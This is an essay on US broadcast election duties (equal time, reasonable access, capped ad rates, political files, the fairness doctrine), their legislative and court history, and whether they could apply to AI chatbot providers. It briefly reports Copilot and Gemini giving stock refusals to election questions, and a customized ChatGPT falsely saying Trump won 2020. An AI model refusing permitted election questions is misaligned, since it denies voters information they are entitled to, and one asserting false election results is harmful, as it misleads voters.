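# What US broadcast election rules suggest for general-purpose AI providers

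## What the broadcast rules require and whom they might be extended to

Radio and television stations in the United States have legal duties during elections that newspapers and websites do not. A station that gives one candidate airtime must offer comparable time to rivals. It must sell advertising time to candidates for federal office at a capped price. It must also name whoever paid for a broadcast and keep a public record of requests to buy political time. Congress imposed the first of these duties in the Radio Act of 1927 and has added to them since. For several decades, a federal agency also required stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues. Many voters now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about elections, so it is worth asking which of these duties could sensibly apply to the companies behind them.

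The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses stations and enforces the rules on how they use their airtime. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal campaign finance law, including the disclaimers that campaigns must put on their advertisements. The FEC's authority covers campaign spending in any medium. The FCC's rules for candidates apply to stations but not to podcasts, streamed video or social media, according to an FCC fact sheet (2022).

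### The five duties

The equal opportunities rule, better known as equal time, is the oldest of the broadcast election rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office* section, a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime must give the same chance to every other candidate for that office. A "use" is an appearance by the candidate's own voice or picture. It need not be political, so a talk show host who runs for office ordinarily triggers the rule by continuing to host. Since 1959 Congress has exempted appearances in genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events (the bona fide news exemption). The FCC requires only comparable time and placement. Rivals must request the time, and the station does not have to seek them out.

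That rule does not oblige a station to put any candidate on air, but a separate rule, reasonable access, does so for federal candidates. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, which became law in February 1972, gave the FCC the power to revoke a station's licence for "willful or repeated failure" to give or sell reasonable amounts of time to federal candidates. The Supreme Court (1981) considered this power in *CBS v. FCC*. Candidates for local office have no such right, though the Congressional Research Service (2004) points out that once a station offers time to one of them, the others in that race can claim it too. The rules also include a price cap, called the lowest unit charge. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, a station may charge a candidate no more than its best commercial customer pays for the same class and length of advertisement at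 the same time of day. Outside groups that buy their own political advertisements do not get this rate.

Sponsor identification is the duty to say on air who paid for a broadcast. Congress has set a stricter version for campaign advertising. If a federal candidate refers to an opponent in a television advertisement, the advertisement must meet two conditions for the candidate to keep the capped rate. It must end with the candidate's image, and it must end with a readable statement, on screen for at least four seconds, that the candidate approved the advertisement and the campaign committee paid for it.

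Each station must keep a political file that logs requests for airtime by candidates and by anyone else whose message concerns a political matter of national importance. Each entry shows whether the station accepted the request, what it charged, when the advertisement ran and who bought it. Stations must keep these entries for at least two years, and the FCC hosts them in a public online database.

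The fifth duty, the fairness doctrine, is no longer in force. Under it, the FCC required stations to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views on them. The FCC dropped the policy in 1987, the same year President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have made it law. Inserra (2026) objects in *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the doctrine forced broadcasters to carry opinions they did not want to support.

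The five duties concern access, price, disclosure and balance. None makes a station responsible for the truth of what a candidate says. The FCC does not check candidates' statements for accuracy, and a station may not censor or reject an advertisement that a candidate has paid for. Much of the worry about chatbots in elections concerns wrong answers, and the broadcast rules offer little guidance on those.

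### Why stations and not newspapers

Broadcasting requires a federal licence, which gives its holder exclusive use of a frequency in an area. In a notice reminding broadcasters of their obligations, the FCC (2026) treats those obligations as part of a bargain. The station gets free use of airwaves too scarce for everyone to share, and in return it must act as a trustee for the public. The airwaves are valuable, and an auction completed in 2017, which moved television spectrum to wireless broadband, raised $19.8 billion. The FCC adds that newspaper owners and online streamers have made no such bargain and may ignore the public interest altogether.

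The licence also gives the FCC power over stations. It can fine a broadcaster, renew its licence for a shorter term, demand an early renewal application or send the application to a hearing. Licensing affects what the Constitution allows as well. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that entitled candidates to reply in newspapers that criticised them, although it had earlier upheld a right of reply against broadcasters. *Resurrecting the Equal Time Rule*, an American Enterprise Institute commentary, puts this contrast at the centre of the debate over the rule. AI companies hold no broadcast licence, and the government has not excluded competitors to make room for them.

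### Providers, deployers and the chatbot answer

A general-purpose AI provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that develops a model usable for many tasks and offers it to the public or to other firms. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or campaign, such as a newspaper that adds a question box for readers or a state party that puts a chatbot on its website. Deployers usually steer the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. One company can be both a provider and a deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models.

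*Generative AI as Digital Media*, a 2024 law review article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, describes how he used ChatGPT's customization feature to make a chatbot that reflected the beliefs of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, without any pushback. When he asked it who won the 2020 election, it replied that Trump had. OpenAI trained the model and Abiri chose the slant, but a voter who came across the result would have seen only a chatbot. In broadcasting, an outside company may produce a programme, but the station that airs it remains responsible for the decision to do so, as the FCC (2026) repeated in its January guidance on equal opportunities. With AI models, no single party has a role equivalent to the station's.

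Even a specialist may struggle to tell whose decision lies behind an answer. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, audited Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in ten languages around the European and US elections of 2024. They distinguish fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, from a separate filter that stops an answer from appearing. They found signs of a filter on election questions, which appeared in May 2024, in the code of Copilot's web page. Microsoft was then running Copilot on OpenAI's models, so a duty would have had to bind both the model's developer and the company running the product to cover both the model's training and the filter.

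Chatbot answers also differ in kind from broadcasts. A broadcast sends the same content on a schedule to everyone in range, while a chatbot answers one person privately, on request, and may answer the next person differently. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the features of chatbots and social media, and several of these features are also relevant to broadcasting. The user converses with the chatbot itself, which usually gives one reply where a search engine gives a page of links. The chatbot can adapt to what it has learnt about the user, and it stops when the user stops asking. The company moderates the answer before the user sees it, often without any visible sign.

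Enforcement of the equal opportunities rule depends on rivals noticing each other's appearances. A candidate sees an opponent on television, or finds the free appearance in the station's political file, and sends in a request. With a chatbot, only the user sees the answer, and an outsider who tries to reproduce it may fail because the same prompt does not reliably produce the same output. To address this, Stanusch and colleagues send prompts automatically and in large numbers, holding the location and browser settings constant. Researchers who do this over months need a fixed list of questions, or probe set, so that they can compare the answers. They also need a means of access, which companies rarely offer.

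### Whether chatbots are media

Abiri thinks the similarities outweigh the differences. He rejects the claim, which he attributes to the companies selling generative AI, that the technology is a revolution requiring wholly new law. In his account, chatbots continue what search engines and social media began. All three run on algorithms that need enormous amounts of data, belong mostly to a handful of global companies, and have taken over the gatekeeping that editors used to do.

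He also expects chatbots to do similar damage. One harm is what he calls the bypass effect, in which information reaches people without passing through local editors or the norms of those editors' community. The other is the echo chamber, which he expects to be worse with chatbots than on social media. Partisan social networks struggle to grow because people want to be where everyone else is. A chatbot's appeal doesn't depend on how many others use it, so a "Republican AI" and a "Democratic AI" could each thrive by telling its own side what it likes to hear. The evidence for this forecast is thin, consisting of his own experiments with custom chatbots and an inference from network effects. He acknowledges that some scholars doubt whether echo chambers exist even on social media.

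Abiri infers a common aim from the common harms. Following the legal scholar Jack Balkin, he wants regulation to produce "trusted and trustworthy" institutions for public discussion. He thinks the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, miss that aim because they concentrate on measurable risks. A company could satisfy every risk assessment and still make its money by holding users' attention at the expense of accuracy. His own remedies, drawn from the debate over social media, include conditions on immunity from lawsuits, more competition, a duty of loyalty to users in handling their data, and a formal role for local civic groups in moderation. He prefers the EU's Digital Services Act as a model because it puts heavier duties on larger platforms. But he concedes that the Act probably does not cover chatbots, since it regulates services that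 spread other people's content and a chatbot creates its own.

Abiri's comparison is with search and social media, so extending it to the rules for radio and television takes a further step. That step is plausible for the rules' aims, since Abiri complains that global platforms belong to no particular community, and the FCC has long licensed stations on the understanding that they will serve one. The means of enforcement don't carry over as easily, because they rely on a local licence that a station can lose.

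The main reply to Abiri is that a chatbot is an interactive tool, not a media outlet, because it responds to what one person typed, while an editor chooses what to put before the public. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, likens a chatbot to an interactive search engine and argues that it is no more a public square than a child's diary. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* notes that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper publisher, cannot review every sentence before it goes out. Developers who feared liability would have to use blunt measures, perhaps blocking whole subjects. Chatbots have already refused election questions. In July 2024, Stanusch and colleagues recorded both Copilot and Gemini giving a stock refusal to an election prompt.

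People who agree that chatbots are interactive still disagree about the legal consequences. Thayer argues that interactivity weakens First Amendment protection and so gives legislators more room to regulate. He relies partly on a federal judge who, early in a suit against Character.AI, was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. An advocate of protection quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* argues the opposite, citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision that violent video games are protected speech. Thayer's argument would not help an election rule much, because he is writing about child safety and advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions, which a rule about election answers would almost certainly be.

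Much of this disagreement disappears when we separate a rule's aim from its mechanism. Abiri's claim is about chatbots' influence on what the public believes, which may be large whether or not anyone edits the answers. The reply is about who counts as the speaker and what act could trigger a duty. It is a good objection to copying the broadcast rules wholesale, but a much weaker one to pursuing the same aims by other means.

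### Four questions for each rule

Each duty therefore needs to be examined separately by asking what harm the rule addressed, what event triggers it, who can check compliance, and what its legal basis is.

The equal opportunities rule is meant to stop broadcast stations from using their privileged access to tilt a race, or "putting their thumbs on the scale", as the FCC puts it. It applies when a candidate appears on air, and rival candidates, who have a strong incentive, check that stations comply. The rule is set by statute and backed by the station's licence. An AI provider whose model favoured one candidate could do comparable harm, but a chatbot that describes a candidate has not put that candidate on air, and rival candidates are not watching its answers.

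The question of legal footing is even harder for AI companies, and it depends on users' rights as well as on whether a chatbot or its maker has a right to speak. Brown (2026), in the philosophical survey *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, points to users' own right to receive information, which may make some forms of chatbot regulation illegitimate. A rule that led providers to refuse questions about candidates would burden voters who want answers as well as the companies.

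## Candidate access to the airwaves, 1927 to 2006

The equal opportunities rule grew out of complaints about the 1924 presidential campaign. *A Congressional History of Political Broadcasting Regulations in the United States* (Lau, 1967) reports that critics accused the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) of censoring political speeches, which it denied, and that the *New Republic* pointed out that the parties had received unequal airtime. Congressman Emanuel Celler complained that the telephone company AT&T had asked him for ten dollars a minute, and he did not know whether his opponents had to pay the same. Parts of the industry also wanted rules. David Sarnoff of RCA thought that a station that charged for its services should be open to anyone with a legitimate right to use them, and should accept government regulation of its rates.

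When the Senate debated a radio bill in 1926, Senator Howell argued that newspapers were a poor model for regulating radio. Anyone who disliked a newspaper could start another one and reply, but the number of radio stations would always be limited, so a few owners would decide what the public heard. This was an early form of the scarcity rationale that the Supreme Court relied on in *Red Lion* (1969) to uphold the fairness doctrine.

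### The compromise of 1927

The bill that reached the Senate would have treated a station as a common carrier, required like a railway to serve all comers on the same terms, whenever it let candidates speak or aired a discussion of a public question. Senator Dill, who managed the bill, replaced this with a narrower duty, which became law. A station could turn away every candidate, but if it admitted one, it had to admit that candidate's rivals. He and his committee worried that a station required to carry anyone who asked would lose control of its schedule, and that the young industry would stop growing.

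Senator Cummins objected that if admitting one candidate meant admitting all of them, enough rivals would demand a turn to fill the schedule, and stations would respond by refusing everyone. Dill accepted the risk because he preferred no candidates on the air to candidates from only one party. Another senator asked whether a candidate who spoke at a civic celebration without mentioning politics would give the opponent a claim to airtime. Dill conceded that the wording allowed that reading and left the question to the regulator.

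President Coolidge signed the Radio Act on 23 February 1927. Section 18, reproduced on the website Early Radio History, required a station that let a legally qualified candidate use it to give equal opportunities to all other candidates for the same office. The station could not censor what candidates broadcast, but it had no duty to admit any candidate. Congress copied the section word for word into the Communications Act of 1934, where it became section 315. *Equal Political Defamation for All* (de Grazia, 1952), a law review article, describes the section as a compromise between the wish to regulate radio's political power and the fear of encroaching on free speech.

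Howell objected to the final text because it covered candidates but not the people who spoke for them, and because it dropped public questions. In 1933 Congress tried to fix both omissions with a bill that would have extended equal treatment to supporters and opponents of candidates and to questions on the ballot. The bill would also have stopped stations from charging political speakers more than regular advertisers. Both houses passed it, but President Hoover did not sign it into law. A commentator could therefore still praise one candidate every night without giving the others a claim under the rule. The rule would likewise not cover what a chatbot tells a voter about a candidate, because the candidate is not the one speaking.

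### How a claim works

A claim requires a legally qualified candidate. The FCC defined the term in 1938, and the definition included people seeking a party's nomination and write-in candidates as well as nominees. EBSCO's reference article *Equal Time Provision* summarises the current test, under which a person must have announced a candidacy, meet the legal requirements for the office and qualify for the ballot or as a write-in. Candidates do not have to show any prospect of winning. State law generally settles whether someone qualifies, though a presidential candidate who qualifies in ten states has wider rights.

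The next element is a "use", an appearance that counts whether or not the candidate approved it. NAB, the broadcasters' trade association, warned its members in *Political Broadcast Catechism & Fairness* (1966) that if an employee ran for office and then read a commercial on camera, every opponent would have a claim to airtime. EBSCO gives the example of Donald Trump's reality show *The Apprentice*, which NBC could not rerun during his 2016 campaign without owing his rivals time. Only favourable appearances count, so an attack advertisement that shows a candidate's face does not entitle the other candidates to airtime.

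A rival must then request time. In 1959, the FCC gave candidates one week after an opponent's appearance to make the request and required them to prove that they were legally qualified (Television Digest, 1959). They must also have been qualified before the appearance, so someone who enters the race afterward is too late.

Finally, the station must offer comparable time. In its early decisions, the FCC considered the likely audience as well as the number of minutes. De Grazia describes rulings that weekday daytime and Saturday evening slots were not comparable to a weekday evening slot. The price must also match. If the first candidate appeared for free, rivals pay nothing, and if the first candidate bought the time, rivals have a right to buy time at the same rate. In 1927, Congressman Blanton asked what would happen if a station charged both a rich candidate and a poor one $5,000. A colleague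 assured him that the regulator could prevent discrimination. The regulator could stop a station from charging candidates different prices, but this did not help a candidate who could not afford the price everyone paid.

The rule relies on rival candidates to enforce it, so a voter who notices unequal treatment cannot claim airtime. If the rival is disorganised, or learns of the appearance eight days later, the imbalance is not corrected.

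### The ban on censorship

The second part of section 18, which barred stations from censoring candidates, raised the question of whether a station was liable when a candidate defamed someone.

In *Sorensen v. Wood* (1932), the Nebraska Supreme Court held a station liable for defamatory remarks that a candidate's supporter had made over the radio. It reasoned that the Act stopped stations from censoring the political content of a speech but did not excuse them from helping to publish a libel. For sixteen years broadcasters followed this ruling and cut defamatory passages from candidates' speeches. In 1948 the FCC used the renewal of a station's licence in Port Huron, Michigan, to announce that stations could not delete defamation and were not liable for it. Because the FCC renewed the licence, no court reviewed the announcement. Station owners now risked the FCC's displeasure if they cut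 a speech and a libel suit in state court if they did not.

De Grazia thought the FCC had misread Congress. The Senate voted in 1926 for an amendment that gave stations immunity, but the final Act omitted it. In 1934, after broadcasters told a Senate committee about the Nebraska decision, Congress re-enacted the section unchanged. He took this to mean that Congress accepted the decision.

The Supreme Court disagreed in *Farmers Educational and Cooperative Union of America v. WDAY* (1959). In 1956, A. C. Townley, a US Senate candidate in North Dakota, claimed time on the station WDAY to answer two opponents. He accused them and the Farmers Union of conspiring to set up a Communist "Soviet" in the state. WDAY broadcast the speech uncut because it believed the law left it no choice, and the union sued both Townley and the station.

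Justice Hugo Black, writing for a five-justice majority, held that a station may not remove defamatory remarks. Even courts find it hard to decide whether a statement is libellous, and a station would have to decide in the middle of a campaign. A cautious station would cut anything doubtful, and a partisan one could use libel as a pretext for cutting whatever it disliked. No court could correct the mistake before the election. Black also held that the station was immune, because it would be unconscionable to punish a station for conduct the law required. He admitted that some of the legislative history pointed the other way, but Congress had also repeatedly declined to let stations avoid liability by censoring, and he thought the two offset each other. The four dissenters would have left state libel law in force.

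A station is immune from liability for a candidate's own broadcast because it has a duty not to alter the broadcast. It may refuse or edit an outside group's advertisement, so it is liable for any it airs. This reasoning would not protect an AI provider, which trains the model that writes an answer and can filter the result.

### Lar Daly and the news exemptions

In 1959, Lar Daly again raised the question that Dill had left to the regulator in 1926. Time's *The Press* column described Daly as an obscure stool jobber who ran repeatedly for mayor of Chicago and for president. He campaigned in an Uncle Sam costume and called himself Lar "America First" Daly. In 1956 he had asked the networks for time to answer President Eisenhower's announcement that he would seek re-election, and Broadcasting Telecasting (1956) reported that NBC refused.

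Early in 1959 Daly entered both the Democratic and the Republican primaries for mayor. His main opponents were the incumbent, Richard J. Daley, and the Republican Timothy Sheehan. Chicago television stations ran film clips of both opponents in their regular newscasts. The clips averaged less than a minute and showed the two men filing their papers and making acceptance speeches. They also showed Sheehan explaining why he was running, and Daley greeting the president of Argentina and opening the annual March of Dimes charity campaign. Daly asked for equal time, the stations refused, and he complained to the FCC.

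The FCC had recently decided a very similar case the other way. In 1957 a Detroit station's newscast showed several new judges taking the oath, one of whom was a candidate for another court. An opponent, Allen Blondy, asked for time. The FCC turned him down because the judge had not arranged the filming and the broadcast was routine news. But on 19 February 1959 it ruled for Daly. It now reasoned that "use" meant "appearance", that an appearance was essentially exposure, and that a candidate gains from exposure no matter who arranged it. It also reasoned that an incumbent can gain a great deal by appearing as a public servant seemingly above the campaign. The FCC added that stations use the public domain, so they have less freedom than newspapers to choose news. CBS, NBC and Westinghouse asked it to reconsider. In June it upheld the ruling in a 41-page decision, conceding that the result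 might seem harsh and referring the problem to Congress.

The ruling made some sense, because a mayor who welcomes a foreign president on the evening news gets valuable exposure that his challengers don't. But the remedy was a problem, because a station would owe time to every candidate on the ballot whenever it covered the mayor at work. Most of the Chicago stations gave Daly his time, while the CBS station, WBBM-TV, petitioned against the ruling. CBS's president, Frank Stanton, said that the FCC was replacing the judgement of news editors with a "ridiculous mathematical formula", and Eisenhower also called the result ridiculous. Television Digest (1959) reported that the FCC had to reassure Chicago that its stations could cover a parade. After losing the primaries, Daly took out a newspaper advertisement announcing that he was a write-in candidate and reminding the stations that he was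 still eligible for airtime.

Congress acted within months. The Senate committee warned that the ruling would "tend to dry up meaningful radio and television coverage of political campaigns". Its bill exempted five kinds of programme, but on the floor Senator Engle persuaded his colleagues to remove panel discussions, which he thought a station could use to favour particular candidates. Senator Long wanted the whole exemption to expire in 1960, because he expected the networks to block any later attempt to withdraw it, but he lost the vote. The House version required a candidate's appearance to be incidental to the presentation of news. The final Act, of 14 September 1959, kept that condition only for documentaries. To be exempt, newscasts, interviews, documentaries and news events had to be "bona fide", or genuine, and the Act counted political conventions as news events.

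The legislators who negotiated the final text set three conditions for interviews. The programme must be regularly scheduled, the broadcaster must control its content, format and participants, and the broadcaster must make those choices for their news value and not to help a candidate.

These changes made the rule harder to apply mechanically, because a rival's claim could now depend on why the station had put the opponent on air. Before 1959 the rival needed to show only that the opponent had appeared. Congressman Moss, who had drafted the House wording, warned that the new test was purely subjective and that a complainant could rarely prove bad faith without evidence of gross favouritism. Congressman Harris, who managed the bill, replied that the test left broadcasters reasonable latitude, provided they used it honestly.

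### Debates from 1960 to 1976

Congress was not sure that the new exemptions covered everything the networks wanted to do in the next presidential election. On 24 August 1960 it suspended the equal opportunities rule for that year's presidential and vice-presidential nominees only. John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon held the first televised presidential debate a month later, and the networks did not have to offer equal airtime to the smaller parties' nominees.

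In 1962 the FCC decided two cases about debates for governor. Radio station WJR had carried the Economic Club of Detroit's debate between the two main candidates in Michigan. The FCC ruled that the broadcast was not exempt and that the station owed time to the Socialist Labor Party, which had won 1,479 of 3,255,991 votes at the previous election. NBC had covered a debate between Nixon and Governor Brown of California at a convention of the news agency United Press International, and the FCC held that the Prohibition Party's candidate was entitled to time. In 1964 it extended this reasoning to press conferences by the president and presidential candidates.

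Presidential candidates held no general-election debates for sixteen years after 1960. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), in an FCC comment written with an association of broadcast journalists, blames the FCC's enforcement of the equal-time rule. Both groups want the rule's exemptions to stay broad. The rule was a serious obstacle, since a network that carried such a debate would have had to offer free time to every minor nominee who asked. But a candidate who is well ahead in the polls has little reason to debate anyway, and could use the rule as a respectable excuse.

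In September 1975, after petitions from CBS and the Aspen Institute, a policy research organisation, the FCC reversed its 1962 position that a debate could not be an exempt news event. The ruling, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Federal Communications Commission* (1975) file, rests mainly on a correction of the legislative history. In 1962 the FCC had required that a candidate's appearance be incidental to the event, which ruled out debates because the candidates were their whole point. It had taken this condition from a House committee's report on an earlier version of the bill. The negotiators had removed the condition for news events, so the FCC had been enforcing a requirement that Congress had rejected.

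The FCC also had to explain why Congress had suspended the rule in 1960 if debates were already exempt. It answered that Congress had acted before the networks and candidates proposed any debates, that the suspension covered appearances in any format, and that in 1960 nobody yet knew how the FCC would interpret the new exemptions.

From then on, a debate counted as on-the-spot coverage of a genuine news event if it resembled the ones in the 1962 cases. In practice, someone other than the broadcaster had to organise it, and the station had to carry it live and in full. Press conferences by any candidate could qualify on similar terms. The FCC refused to treat them as news interviews because the candidate decides when a press conference happens, so it is neither regularly scheduled nor under the broadcaster's control.

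The Democratic National Committee opposed the change. It valued the "automatic and mathematical" precision of the old reading and feared that a president running for re-election would call press conferences at will while challengers struggled for coverage. The FCC declined to distinguish a president's official press conferences from political ones because doing so would have required it to judge their content.

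Two commissioners dissented. Robert Lee argued that a broadcaster could now decide that only the major candidates were newsworthy, cover their debates and ignore everyone else. Benjamin Hooks thought debates were staged campaign events that produced little news. He pointed out that a candidate whom the organisers left out would miss the debate and also have no claim to other time. The majority replied that broadcasters had held a wide exemption for newscasts for fifteen years without apparent abuse. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because proving abuse meant proving a motive. Hooks also cited a case from the same year, *Star Stations of Indiana*, in which, by his account, a broadcaster had repeatedly looked for ways to favour particular candidates.

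Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter debated on television in 1976. In 1983 the FCC went further and allowed broadcasters to organise exempt debates themselves. Minor candidates, who had been able to make debates impractical, could now be excluded with no remedy under the rule. Congress and the FCC have never found a version that avoids both results. A rule that counts every candidate lets a party with 1,479 votes prevent a broadcast, but limiting it to serious candidates requires somebody to decide who is serious. Since 1975 the debate's organiser has made that decision, and the broadcaster has judged whether the event is news.

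### From *Donahue* to *The Tonight Show*

The exemption for news interviews widened more slowly. Through the 1960s and 1970s the FCC limited it to traditional programmes in the style of *Meet the Press*. In 1984 it accepted *Donahue*, a syndicated daytime talk show. It reasoned that Congress had wanted more coverage of campaigns and that broadcasters should be free to invent new kinds of interview. When assessing motive, the FCC said it would defer to the broadcaster's judgement of what was newsworthy unless it was unreasonable or in bad faith.

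The FCC later exempted parts of *Jerry Springer* in 1994, Bill Maher's interviews on *Politically Incorrect* in 1999 and interviews on Howard Stern's radio show in 2003. In 2006 Phil Angelides, the Democratic candidate for governor of California, complained about eleven television stations after his opponent, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, appeared on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*. The FCC held that the programme's interviews were exempt. It declined to follow a 1960 decision about Jack Paar's entertainment programme, and said that ranking some kinds of news as more genuine than others would intrude on programme content and raise First Amendment doubts. The FCC's deference to broadcasters was at its highest in this decision, and the agency drew back from it in guidance on talk shows in January 2026.

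By 2006 the free appearances most likely to trigger the rule were those outside news formats, such as acting roles or comedy sketches. California's 2003 election to recall its governor had 135 candidates. According to the AEI commentary on the rule, network lawyers cancelled a sketch on Craig Kilborn's *Late Late Show* ten minutes before the programme began because it made fun of two of the candidates and they feared the other 133 would claim time. Cummins had predicted this kind of avoidance in 1926. It is hard to know how often it happens, because a programme that a station decides not to make leaves no record and gives nobody anything to complain about.

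### The right to buy time

Lau observes that broadcasters also avoided giving the major parties free time for campaign speeches, because they would have had to give as much to every splinter group. The major parties therefore bought most of their airtime. Their spending on radio and television time in the general election rose from $7.8 million in 1956 to $14.2 million in 1960 and $24 million in 1964. Television was growing quickly and would have attracted more campaign money under any rule, so Lau's figures do not show how much of the increase came from section 315. But the increase does explain why Newton Minow, a former FCC chairman, feared that a "dollar-wall" would keep able candidates off the air and help the ones who owed most to their donors.

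Congress responded in the campaign finance law of 1971 with reasonable access and the lowest unit charge. Section 18 had left stations free to satisfy the equal opportunities rule by refusing all political advertising. Reasonable access removed that option, at least for federal races, and EBSCO's *Radio Censorship* explains that this was its aim. Political parties and outside groups gained no right of access.

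A dispute over the 1980 election led the networks to challenge the new right. In October 1979 President Carter's campaign committee asked each of the three networks to sell it half an hour of airtime in early December, when he planned to announce that he would run again. CBS offered only five-minute slots, and ABC and NBC said it was too early to sell political time. The FCC found all three in violation. In *CBS v. FCC* (1981) the Supreme Court upheld both the finding and the FCC's way of judging such cases by six votes to three.

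Under that test, stations may refuse to sell time before a campaign has begun. The FCC decides for itself when that is. After that, a station must consider each request individually and try to meet the candidate's stated purpose. It may consider how much time it has already sold to the candidate, how badly the broadcast would disrupt its schedule and how many rivals are likely to ask for the same. If it refuses or offers less, it must give reasons based on a realistic danger rather than a remote possibility. A blanket policy, such as never selling half-hour slots, fails the test. The majority thought this a limited right that served voters as well as candidates. The dissenters objected that the FCC had replaced the broadcasters' judgement with its own.

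The right does not let a candidate insist on a particular programme, and a station may keep political advertising out of its newscasts. A dispute in the 1990s was over whether a station could also move an advertisement because of its content. Daniel Becker, a candidate for Congress in Georgia in 1992, wanted to show graphic images of aborted foetuses. After viewers complained about one of his advertisements, a station in Atlanta refused to carry a half-hour programme of his except between midnight and six in the morning. The FCC decided that stations could, in good faith, move such material to hours when fewer children were watching.

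A federal appeals court overturned that decision in *Becker v. FCC* (1996). It held that moving an advertisement because of its content denied the candidate reasonable access and also amounted to censorship. Under the overturned decision, a station could have moved any candidate whose message it found distasteful to hours when few people were watching, and candidates who wanted a decent audience would have softened what they said. The court ruled this way despite a real concern about children. Together, the two duties mean that a station must sell a federal candidate time and may not choose a worse slot because of what the candidate intends to say.

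### What candidates and outside groups pay

Congress first regulated the price of political time in 1952, when it barred stations from charging candidates more than other customers for comparable time. The lowest unit charge is more generous because it gives candidates the best customer's rate during the 45-day and 60-day windows, even if that customer got the rate by buying in bulk. If a station charges $1,000 for a single spot but $700 each to a car dealer who buys hundreds, a candidate who buys one spot of the same class during a window pays $700.

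The class matters because stations sell several kinds of spot. Some cost less because the station may displace them if another buyer offers more, and a candidate who wants a guaranteed slot cannot demand the price of a displaceable one. The cap therefore depends on the time of day, the type of spot and the station's recent deals, and a candidate has to rely on the station to calculate it. Here too Congress covered candidates but not the people who speak on their behalf. Stations can charge political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, as much as they are willing to pay.

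The difference became important after 2010, when the Supreme Court loosened the limits on contributions to PACs. Moshary (2020), in *Price discrimination in political advertising*, used FCC data on the 2012 presidential election and found that PACs paid 32 percent more than the regulated rates for campaigns. To study how stations set the higher price, Moshary had to separate the effect of demand on prices from the effect of prices on demand, and did so using the mismatch between television markets and state borders. The results suggest that stations charged PACs according to how much the PACs were willing to pay for particular kinds of viewer.

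Other measurements from 2012 show larger gaps. The Sunlight Foundation's *Las Vegas* (2012) found that in the last weeks of the campaign in that heavily contested city, candidates received an average discount of $364 on a thirty-second spot that typically cost $946, so other buyers paid about 63 percent more than candidates. A spot check in TVNewsCheck's *Super PACs Pay Up To 4x More For TV Spots* found outside groups paying up to four times as much, with the largest gaps in the evening peak, though the trade publication acknowledged that like-for-like comparisons were hard to find. One crowded market near election day is likely to show a wider gap than the country as a whole, so Moshary's estimate is the better guide to the usual difference.

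At any of these figures, the cap gives an advantage to money that the candidate controls. The Sunlight Foundation cited this advantage to help explain why viewers in 2012 saw more advertisements from Barack Obama and his allies than from Mitt Romney and his. More of the Republican money passed through outside groups, which got less airtime for each dollar. Whether this is desirable depends on the rule's purpose. The cap favours advertising that a candidate must answer for over advertising by groups that voters may never have heard of, and it somewhat weakens the influence of large donors. It does not help candidates without money, and it protects state and local candidates only where stations choose to sell them time, as Marketplace's *How much did that political ad cost* (2023) noted of more recent campaigns.

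Stations bear the cost of the discount, but they can limit it by offering commercial customers fewer bargains during the protected weeks, since any such bargain also sets the price for candidates. Even so, the prices that campaigns paid in 2012 dropped once the 60-day window opened.

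## The fairness doctrine, 1949 to 2000

The candidate rules did not cover commentators who campaigned for one side, as Senator Howell complained in 1927, but the fairness doctrine did. It applied to public issues and to the overall balance of a station's programmes, so it is the closest precedent in broadcasting for demanding that chatbots treat political questions even-handedly.

### Two duties

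In 1929, twenty years before the fairness doctrine, the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, declared that the public interest required "ample play for the free and fair competition of opposing views", and it applied this standard when licences came up for renewal. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) describes the case of Bob Shuler, a Methodist preacher in Los Angeles whose radio attacks on corruption reached about 600,000 listeners and helped force the district attorney and the city prosecutor out of office. The commission refused to renew his station's licence after a hearing in which the former city prosecutor led the case against him, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1932. Samples and Matzko oppose extending broadcast standards to the internet, and Shuler did repeat unverified rumours, but a newspaper that had printed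 the same attacks would have faced libel suits rather than closure.

At the start of the 1940s the FCC tried to ban opinion altogether. It renewed the licence of a Boston station that had criticised President Roosevelt's New Deal only after the owner promised to broadcast no more editorials. Other stations avoided controversy in response. In 1949 the FCC reversed itself in a report called *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, which became the basis of the fairness doctrine.

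The report set out the doctrine's two duties, to cover controversial public issues and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The station chose the issues, speakers and format, and did not have to balance each programme or give each side equal time. If nobody would sponsor the other side, the station had to air it at its own expense. If nobody offered a suitable programme, the station had to find one.

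A 1963 dispute shows how much discretion the doctrine left to stations. WKUL, a station in Cullman, Alabama, had carried a programme against the nuclear test-ban treaty and refused free time to the treaty's supporters. The FCC ruled that a station could not leave out the other side because it lacked a sponsor. But the FCC accepted WKUL's explanation that the station had covered the other side in other programmes, and the supporters got no airtime.

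The fairness doctrine protected the audience's interest in hearing several views. It ordinarily gave no particular person a right to present them, whereas the equal opportunities rule gave rival candidates a personal claim to airtime.

Congress acknowledged the doctrine in 1959, when it exempted news programmes from the equal opportunities rule. At Senator Proxmire's urging, it added that stations still had to "afford reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views" on important issues. It was unclear whether this made the FCC's policy a statutory duty, a question that became important in the 1980s.

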